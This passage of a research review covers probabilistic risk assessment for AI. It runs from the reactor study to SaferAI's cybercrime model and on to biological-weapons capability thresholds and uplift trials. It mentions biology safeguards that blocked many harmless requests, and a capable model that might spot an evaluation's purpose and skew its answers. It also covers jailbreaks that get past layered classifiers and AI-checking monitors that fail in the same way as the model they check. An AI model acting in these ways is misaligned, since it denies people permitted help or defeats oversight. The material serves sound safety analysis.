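| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Accidents in water-cooled reactors of the type studied | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 19% |
| American reactors of that type only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

There are good reasons for each choice. Three cores melted at Fukushima, but a single tsunami cut the power that all three depended on, so they are not three independent tests of the estimate. Chernobyl had a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never analysed. Some lists are longer than the one above because they include partial melts, such as those in two French gas-cooled reactors in 1969 and 1980.

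All four rates are 2.5 to 5 times the study's estimate but below its upper bound. This suggests that the estimate was too low, but the fairest comparison, with American reactors, rests on one accident. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year, which is too wide to show whether the estimate was too low.

The reactors have also changed. Rasmussen's team warned against applying its figures beyond the first 100 reactors or about five years, because it expected safety to improve. Operators and regulators made many changes after Three Mile Island, and a follow-up study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, found American plants somewhat safer than the original had. The American record since 1979 is consistent with that finding, but some 4,500 reactor-years without a core melt can only show that the rate is below about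 one per 1,500 reactor-years.

People who know the study well still disagree about how good it was. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the estimate with three sets of reactor records and concluded that it could not be too low. Four more cores have melted since, so that conclusion was overconfident. Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, said in 2015 that the frequencies had turned out "more or less right". That is fair if being wrong by a factor of four counts as roughly right, but it is too kind to the study's treatment of natural disasters. Rasmussen's team recognised that a loss of power could melt a core. It judged that floods and tidal waves would hardly affect the total because designers had already allowed for them, but the wave at Fukushima was larger than the plant could withstand.

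### Applying the method to AI

The reactor study appeals to AI researchers because it estimated the risk of an accident without waiting for one to happen. Jackson and colleagues cite it as a particular inspiration for breaking a catastrophe into smaller events whose probabilities people can estimate. One group has built a model of AI-assisted cybercrime this way.

The reactor study's method does not transfer easily to AI because it assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. A reactor has a list of parts with known jobs, but a general-purpose AI model has no comparable list, because the same network may draft a letter, write software or advise a patient. Nobody can yet trace most of the model's decisions step by step. Its errors can also look like correct answers, whereas a stopped pump is usually easy to recognise.

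Rasmussen's trees were also incomplete, so incompleteness alone does not make an AI risk model worthless. But engineers could later add fires and operator mistakes to the trees and apply them to plants that would run for decades. AI developers replace their systems much sooner, and analysts have no failure records for the branches of an AI risk tree like the records industry had kept on valves. Deliberate misuse is even harder to model, because it resembles the sabotage that the reactor team declined to quantify.

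Common-cause failure is likely to be a serious problem for AI systems that check one another. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 1 task in 100, and a second copy, used as a checker, misses 1 error in 100. If the two fail independently, 1 dangerous error gets through in every 10,000 tasks. But copies of a model have the same training and may miss the same errors. If the checker misses half of the first copy's errors, 1 gets through in every 200 tasks, which is fifty times as many. A developer should therefore measure how often the checker misses that model's own errors, rather than multiply two separate failure rates.

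*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) answers the objection about missing parts by having assessors work through a structured list of an AI system's *aspects* instead. These fall into four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. For each aspect, assessors ask what harm the system could cause by being good at something and by being bad at it. For example, a system that knows a lot about medicines might help a poisoner, while one that knows too little might tell a parent the wrong dose for a child.

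The assessors then trace possible routes to harm forward and backward, much as event trees and fault trees do. They place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it a single probability, and write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

When the data are poor, a broad band is more honest than a figure like 1 in 20,000, but people can still draw the band too narrowly, which is the problem Lewis and colleagues found. Even a band that is wide enough may not settle the decision. If a developer will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster, an estimate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 does not show whether the system is acceptable. It may still show which danger to work on first. The reactor study proved most useful in this way, and its finding about small leaks held up much better than its overall estimate. An AI assessment can help in the same way only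 with the dangers it includes, and a list of aspects makes omissions less likely but does not rule them out.

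## A numerical model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Police forces, insurers and security companies have counted cyberattacks for years, so cybercrime is better documented than most harms AI might cause, but the records do not show how much AI adds. In December 2025 SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit, tried to estimate this by breaking attacks into smaller parts, as Rasmussen's team had done with reactor accidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

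### Scenarios and their parts

SaferAI first chose which attacks to model. It sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, which gave 560 combinations. It dropped the unrealistic ones, the near-duplicates and those where AI was unlikely to help, and favoured kinds of attack that were already common. The remaining nine range from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's best hackers. Two involve extorting small and large companies, and two involve sabotaging small and large electricity networks. SaferAI measured all harm in dollars, so the model leaves out harms such as the deaths of patients when a hospital loses power.

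The second step breaks each scenario into four quantities:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of passing each stage of an attack. SaferAI listed the stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 tactics. It assumed that an attacker must get through every stage, and asked for the chance of passing each one given success at the one before. This resembles a fault tree, but with one branch for each tactic instead of one for each component. Finer detail would make each question easier to answer, but two experts might then picture different attacks, and multiplying their answers would not give the chance of success for either attack.

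In the third step, SaferAI estimated the loss without AI, or with AI too weak to help. It took the figures from police, security companies and the press, mostly from the two or three years before criminals began to use AI widely. A specialist then reviewed each model. To test the review, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but SaferAI tested only one reviewer once, and a reviewer who starts from somebody else's figures may still stay too close to them.

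### Small-business ransomware without AI

SaferAI's most detailed published example concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the example, groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million. Such groups are usually *affiliates*, which use a larger gang's software and give the gang a share of the ransom.

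Nobody has a full count of affiliates. LockBit, once the largest gang, had 193. From this Murray and colleagues guessed at 150 for each of the three biggest gangs and 50 for each of five others, or 700 altogether, and then narrowed the number down:

| Affiliates that | Share kept | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Exist at all | | 700 |
| Are organised groups of about ten people | just under a third | 200 |
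| Attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Use the form of extortion in the scenario | 40% | 32 |
| Break in by the route in the scenario | 29% | about 10 |

The first two shares are assumptions, though data on victims gives some support for the second. The last two come from published figures, but those describe attacks, so a group that attacks often is counted many times. SaferAI estimated 1 group with lower values for the first three shares and 40 with higher values.

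SaferAI estimated the number of attempts in three ways. A group of ten has enough staff time for about 150 a year. Records of past successes suggested 350. A group that wants one ransom a month to keep its members motivated would need about 400. SaferAI settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because it trusted the staffing estimate most.

The other two estimates are less reliable than they look. Both assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but SaferAI's own figure is 6.4%. Using that figure would raise the estimates to roughly 550 and 625, above the top of the range. The 350 could instead be too high, because some of the records count successes per affiliate, and SaferAI treated them as successes per person and multiplied by ten. If those affiliates were groups, the 350 should be nearer 35. Settling this would require knowing how many people used each affiliate account.

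The 6.4% comes from nine stages at which an attack could fail. SaferAI's most likely values for the chance of passing each stage range from 50% to 90%, and their product is about the same as if every stage had a 74% chance. An attack can therefore be likely to pass any given stage but very likely to fail at one of the nine.

For the loss, SaferAI assumed that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. One survey had found that more than half of victims paid, but it may have asked only about each company's worst attack. Repairs and lost business add another $650,000. Multiplying the central values gives:

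10 groups × 200 attempts = 2,000 attempts a year

2,000 × 6.4% = 128 successful attacks

128 × ($165,000 + $650,000) ≈ $104 million a year

Four-fifths of that total is the cost of recovery, so an AI system that doubled every ransom would add only about 20%. A system that doubled the chance of success would double the total.

### How the ranges combine

SaferAI gave each quantity a low and a high value as well, chosen so that the truth had a 5% chance of lying below the low one and a 5% chance of lying above the high one. Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, produces an absurdly wide range:

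| | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group a year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success (product of nine stages) | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
| Ransom per success, averaged over all victims | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Yearly loss | $29,000 | $104 million | $16 billion |

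The ends of this range are practically impossible, because all 13 quantities in the model would have to be extreme in the same direction at once. Even two independent quantities both fall below their low values only one time in 400.

*Monte Carlo simulation*, SaferAI's sixth step, deals with this by drawing values at random. A computer picks a value for each quantity, choosing values near the most likely one more often, and multiplies them. It then starts again with fresh values. Three draws might look like this:

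| Draw | Groups | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 120 | 3% | $0.6 million | $9 million |
| 2 | 12 | 210 | 7% | $0.9 million | $159 million |
| 3 | 30 | 350 | 12% | $1.3 million | $1.6 billion |

The middle 9,000 of the 10,000 simulated results give a 90% range for the yearly loss. For the ransomware example, a rough calculation that treats all 13 quantities as independent gives a range of about $3 million to $540 million. The exact ends depend on the curve the analyst fits to each quantity, but the upper end will be something like a hundred times the lower one. The number of groups contributes more to this spread than any other quantity, so an analyst with money for one further study should probably spend it on counting groups.

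If attacks become easier, more criminals will attempt them, so a high chance of success should often go with a high number of groups. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model instead treats the two as independent. Including the connection would widen the range and raise the average loss. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and probably miss the rare, enormous attack that can account for most of a decade's losses.

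### Asking experts what AI changes

SaferAI's fourth step was to pick indicators of how capable an AI system is, which it needed to estimate the effect of AI. It considered about two dozen *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the nine scenarios depend on.

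No data link scores on these benchmarks to the number of criminal gangs or the size of a ransom, so in the fifth step SaferAI turned to expert judgment. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated what each quantity would be if criminals had full access to an AI system that could reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

SaferAI used a version of expert elicitation called the IDEA protocol. Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers with a facilitator. Finally, each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the researchers combine these second estimates.

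Suppose one expert thinks an AI system would raise the number of ransomware groups from 10 to 15, and another says 60. When they discuss their estimates, they learn that the first was thinking only of existing gangs, while the second expected lone criminals to start doing the work of ten people. The first expert might then raise the estimate to 25, or stay at 15 and widen the range. The discussion separates real disagreement from different readings of the question. Making the second round of estimates private makes it easier for experts to resist a confident colleague.

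For SaferAI's ransomware model, each expert gave about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then took part in a second round. One model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so they estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios.

SaferAI checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as people who take their colleagues' disagreement seriously should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.80 for another. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI estimate, apparently without noticing that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable.

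When SaferAI combined the answers, each draw of the simulation took all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This keeps each expert's answers together, so the final range also includes the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. At least three-quarters of the draws were below the average increase in losses, because a minority of very high draws pulled the average up.

### AI models as estimators

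For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of a panel. It told the model to answer as five different specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Both human experts and the AI model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The AI model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying quantities compounds such errors. If two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low, even if every probability is correct. In places, the experts' estimate of the increase in total losses was more than ten times the AI model's.

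The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because an estimator who mostly repeated the starting figures would also have come close. Humans and AI began from the same no-AI figures, and a probability that starts at 70% has little room to rise. The AI model also sometimes predicted a smaller effect from a more capable system, although SaferAI had told it that the system could do all the easier tasks too.

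AI estimators are cheap enough to rerun whenever a new model comes out, unlike human panels. But in a September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson and colleagues note that it is circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are. A more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Policymakers may also distrust AI estimates even if they are as good as human ones. A sensible compromise would be to let AI draft the model and reserve the scarce human experts for the quantities, where human and AI estimates differ most.

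### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. They rose considerably further for an AI system that could solve every benchmark task SaferAI had selected. The largest increase at the 2025 level was in fraud by amateurs. The most important of the four quantities varied by scenario. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

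The two exceptions, where AI apparently *reduced* losses, were extortion from large companies and espionage by top state hackers. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The AI estimator allowed for the possibility that the tools of the time slowed skilled attackers down, which they may have done. It also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates, and this alone can lower the estimated loss.

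SaferAI's formula for the average of a quantity shows how. If a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest, the average is (a + 4m + b)/6. Suppose that without AI the most likely loss from an attack is $1 million, but it could be anything from nothing to $14 million. The estimator thinks that AI makes no difference and answers $1 million again, with a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million:

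Without AI: (0 + 4 × 1 + 14)/6 = $3 million

With AI: (0.5 + 4 × 1 + 1.5)/6 = $1 million

The average loss falls by two-thirds, even though nobody has claimed that AI helped the victim. The same effect probably also made some of the seven increases smaller.

SaferAI does not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions, but thinks they can help with relative questions, such as which defence to improve first. That is reasonable for comparisons within the ransomware model, because an error in the number of gangs affects every option equally. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because the narrow ranges distorted some scenarios more than others.

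All nine models also leave out the developer's safeguards and any improvement in victims' defences, which could change the results a great deal. They assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defences stay fixed, although defenders can use AI too. SaferAI expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true when the defenders are small companies, but keeping defences fixed pushes every estimate upwards.

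### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A month after SaferAI's papers, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a related method in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Unlike SaferAI, they wanted to determine when AI has made a cyber risk intolerable. AI developers' own limits for hacking ability mostly depend on undefined words like "meaningful" and "significant", and few include a probability.

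They suggested building a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that fraudsters have got hold of a highly capable AI system this year. If they have, losses from a certain fraud have a 60% chance of doubling, and if they have not, a 10% chance:

Chance that losses double = (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 25%

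The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If losses double, the chance that the fraudsters have the system rises to 0.18/0.25, or 72%. An analyst can then update everything else that depends on that variable. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but they are simplified to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, and they cannot be used for most inferences from outcomes to causes.

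Berkeley's version could include defences and safeguards as variables, so a regulator could ask which of them would do most to keep the risk below a limit. But it would need a very large number of probabilities. A single variable that depends on ten others, each with two possible states, needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect network would not show how much risk is too much, which society has to decide. They worked through phishing as an example but did not propose a numerical limit.

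SaferAI's method is better for finding the weak point in a known kind of attack, and Berkeley's is better for tracking whether several developments together are bringing a limit closer. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom had worked on one method or the other, concluded that the field should keep several models and compare them, as climate scientists do. If two models give different estimates of the total loss but the same safeguard reduces it most in both, a decision-maker can still use them to choose a safeguard.

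Their workshop also identified problems that neither method solves. Most models treat their quantities as unrelated, even though an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. A model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. A set of scenarios also covers only some of the possible attacks, so its total is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Nine scenarios can therefore show that the risk exceeds a limit, but not that it stays below one.

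Under the European Union's Code of Practice, signatories that provide the most advanced models nevertheless commit to modelling each systemic risk, including cyberattacks, with methods that are at least "state of the art". Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define that phrase and that specialists have not agreed on what it means. The Code also calls for an estimate of the harm's likelihood and severity, but the estimate may be qualitative, so a company could comply by calling a risk "unlikely" and "severe" without doing any of the arithmetic above.

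### The calibration objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have questioned whether numbers like these mean anything. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster can base a sound probability on a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, but without either is only putting a number on a feeling. A good record of predicting ordinary events, such as elections, does not show that someone can predict events with no precedent.

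The underlying issue is *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and there are hardly any about the effect of future AI on crime.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about human extinction. Cybercrime is an easier case because new attacks happen every day, and the no-AI part of SaferAI's model rests on real, though messy, data. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies fully to the fifth step, because the nine people who judged what a benchmark score means for the number of criminal gangs had never learned the right answer to that kind of question.

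SaferAI's main reply is that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts that AI will multiply losses by ten and losses stay flat, the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase can be defended after almost any outcome. Publishing each quantity also lets critics say exactly which one they reject. For example, nobody could have found the problems described above with the number of attempts in a report that just rated the risk "high".

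Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model is meant to support reasonable decisions, which does not require perfect prediction. They suggest checking the parts of the model that can be checked. If varying a doubtful quantity barely changes the result, an error in that quantity matters less. Researchers can also test a single stage with an experiment that measures how much AI helps novices, and compare the finding with what the experts expected.

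These are good reasons to build such models, but they do not show that the estimates are accurate. SaferAI's numbers can be useful for deciding where to look next even if they are wrong by a factor of ten. They would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on how much a model may add to the cost of crime, such as $1 billion a year, because an error of that size would determine whether the model complied. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against numerical limits, which are what regulators would most like to use risk models for.

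### Why events have not yet tested the model

SaferAI's measure of AI ability soon became outdated. SaferAI had chosen its benchmarks partly because no AI model came close to a perfect score, but leading models have since solved practically all of Cybench. Once a benchmark is saturated, a system that can just manage the hardest puzzle gets the same score as one that is far more capable, so the risk model must give both the same estimate of risk.

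Jackson and colleagues welcome a move towards more open-ended and realistic tests, such as the simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses. SaferAI would have to question its experts again to link the results of such tests to criminal losses.

Known attacks do not test the estimates either. Jackson and colleagues begin their Berkeley paper with two cases from 2025 that the AI developer Anthropic documented. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The second case seems to conflict with SaferAI's result that AI reduced losses from espionage by top state hackers. But neither case shows how much damage the attackers would have done without AI, and both happened before SaferAI published its models.

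SaferAI's models imply that losses will grow as AI improves, so a few years without a rise in attacks would count against them. But a rise would do little to support their specific estimates. Someone who expects AI to double losses and someone who expects it to multiply them by ten would both predict more attacks. If the first puts the chance of a visible rise at 95% and the second at 99%, seeing one should barely change anyone's view of who is right.

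A count of reported attacks would also measure something different from SaferAI's estimate, which is in dollars. If a regulator received eight times as many reports of break-ins as the year before, the damage could have grown by much more or much less than eightfold. A break-in at one supplier can produce reports from all its customers. Companies may also be reporting a larger share of what happens, as with the incident databases.

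It is also unclear which of SaferAI's estimates to compare with a given year's losses. SaferAI assumes that every attacker has the AI system in question, but real attackers use a mixture of systems, and many probably use something weaker than the best AI available. Flat losses could mean that the estimates were too high, that few criminals had the best systems, or that victims had improved their defences.

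Researchers are also losing the ability to compare cybercrime with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues note that as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, researchers will find fewer attacks that certainly did not involve it. The figure for 2026 losses without AI will then be an estimate too, and any error in it would look just like an effect of AI.

A fair test of the ransomware model would need a prediction written down in advance and a record of the same quantities: the number of successful attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees, what the victims paid, and what recovery cost them. Privacy regulators already collect breach reports, and could add company size and losses to their forms at little cost. With a year of such reports from several countries, researchers could check whether 128 successful attacks and $815,000 per attack were roughly right, even if AI's share of the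 harm remained in dispute.

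## Biological weapons and the use of capability tests and trials

Risk analysts have even less data on biological weapons than on ransomware. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and no known attack since the Second World War has come close to killing 100,000. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks puts an upper bound on the risk. Eighty years without a catastrophe put the yearly chance below about 3.7%, using the equation behind the rule of three. But that bound is loose, and nearly all of those years passed before attackers could turn to chatbots for help.

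AI developers have therefore concentrated on the hazard, which they limit with capability thresholds.

### If-then frameworks

Large developers write their own rules for this, often called if-then commitments, in which the company promises to protect a model in certain ways if it can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

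Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the policy's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set similar thresholds, called "High" and "Critical".

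Some of Anthropic's commitments hold whatever its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, one of these is to keep at least "ASL-3" protections (for AI Safety Level 3) on models that reach the weapons thresholds. In 2024 Anthropic described the four layers it was planning for users:

- rules on who gets access to which version of a model;
- *classifiers*, smaller AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block dangerous ones;
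- slower, more thorough checks after the conversation;
- a rapid response to *jailbreaks*, which are wordings that get past the safeguards.

As with a reactor's backup pumps, four layers are worth much less if the same disguised request gets past all of them.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Aviation has a true risk threshold. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. CB-1 has no such number because it limits the hazard rather than the risk.

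Suppose that 20 people a year seriously attempt to start an epidemic, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and that a new AI model doubles that chance. Suppose also that a government will tolerate a yearly risk of 0.1%:

20 attempts × 2/100,000 = 0.04% a year, within the limit

60 attempts × 2/100,000 = 0.12% a year, over the limit

Any test of the model would give the same result in both cases, so a developer that uses only a capability threshold would treat them alike, even though only one is tolerable by the government's standard.

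Developers have a practical reason to prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model before releasing it but cannot count would-be attackers. But these thresholds are vague, as are developers' limits for hacking, because they do not quantify "meaningful" help.

### The safeguard decisions of 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but said it could no longer do so.

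The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed the company to release a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and had the stronger safeguards. Opus 4 was too close to a threshold to meet the first condition.

Anthropic's evidence included a small trial in which people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave plans written with only the internet an average score of 25%, and plans written with Opus 4 an average of 63%. A better plan is still far from a weapon, but Anthropic had no evidence of how much plans could improve before they posed a real danger.

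If a model fails an easy biology test, it is unlikely to guide anybody through difficult laboratory work, so the failure is good evidence of safety. A pass is much weaker evidence of danger, because laboratory work takes more than answering questions. Every developer whose models start to pass therefore loses its reason for calling them safe, while still having little evidence that they are dangerous.

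OpenAI faced the same choice two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It had tested the system on questions about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI defined "High" capability as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but it treated the system as High and switched on the matching safeguards. It gave GPT-5 the same rating in August.

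Both decisions were sensible, because a company can relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary but cannot take back instructions that somebody has already used. However, both companies were applying rules they had written and could change. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company publishes a marked-up copy of each change, so outsiders can at least see what it has altered.

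Anthropic has since become more confident that its models are dangerous enough to need the safeguards. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons. In September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because the safeguards had been stopping too many harmless ones. The company still blocked work in fields like virology and toxicology that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

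False alarms are hard to avoid when misuse is rare. Suppose one biology conversation in a million is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of malicious conversations while wrongly blocking 1% of innocent ones. For every malicious conversation it stops, it would also block about 10,000 innocent ones from students, doctors and researchers. Cutting false alarms by 85% would still leave about 1,500.

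Anthropic now sells the same model in two forms to reduce this problem. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

### Knowledge tests and expert red-teaming

Knowledge tests are the least expensive way to assess a model, but they provide the least direct evidence about actual harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Until then, developers had used models' below-expert performance to help rule out serious risk. METR writes that most biology tests can no longer be used this way.

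Tests can also measure how well people do with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times higher. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The improvement is large, though the AI users still got about five answers in six wrong. On one set of long written questions about virology, they did no better than the others.

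*Expert red-teaming* comes somewhat closer to real misuse. Specialists question a model at length, try to get around its refusals, and judge whether its advice would work. Unlike a test with a fixed list of questions, this method lets them follow up on vague answers. But the result depends on the opinions of a few people, and companies usually keep the details secret for good reason.

Longer tasks also reveal weaknesses that short questions do not. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models were getting better at biology questions but still struggled to complete a laboratory design task from start to finish.

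Planning trials like the one for Opus 4 add a comparison group, but participants don't have to carry out their plans. The AI developer Reflection ran one before releasing its Beam model. A handful of novices wrote plans with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of the Kimi group's total, so the rest of the group scored around 10 points between them.

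Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores offer some support for this, but comparing two models cannot show how much either one adds to an internet search. The comparison is better suited to the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would increase the existing risk, though the trial was too small to provide much evidence even on that.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

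Testing whether AI helps people do laboratory work requires observing people in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, did this in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biological safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Each group worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got safety training, a stocked laboratory and a description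 of each goal, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favoured AI. People with AI did better at growing cells: 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Completion rates were higher with AI for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves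 less weight than the main result.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with access to AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### What the null result can exclude

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so two more successes with AI would have put that group slightly ahead. The AI group would have needed 13 successes to reach statistical significance on the trial's own test. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

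A null result of this kind still counts against large effects. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that AI either makes no difference or improves the odds of success by a particular amount, and gives each possibility 50%. The nine successes, and how they fell between the two groups, should change that belief as follows:

| If AI multiplied the odds of success by | Share of AI users who would succeed, if 6.6% do without it | Belief in that effect after the trial |
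|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 30% |
| 3 | 17% | 14% |
| 5 | 26% | 3% |

The trial therefore makes it very unlikely that mid-2025 AI turned a quarter of such novices into competent virus-makers within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence on whether AI doubled their chances of success. A doubling could matter for a harm this grave, particularly if many people tried.

The result also applies only to the conditions of the trial. Active Site made success easier by supplying the materials and the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, and by keeping the tasks separate instead of requiring a whole project. But 39 four-hour sessions amount to about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined person could spend a year.

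### How quickly the result went out of date

Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. One of METR's researchers helped lead the trial, which METR says cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

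*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, suggests that the age of the models matters a great deal. It re-examines the DNA task, in which people had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with asking for the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle.

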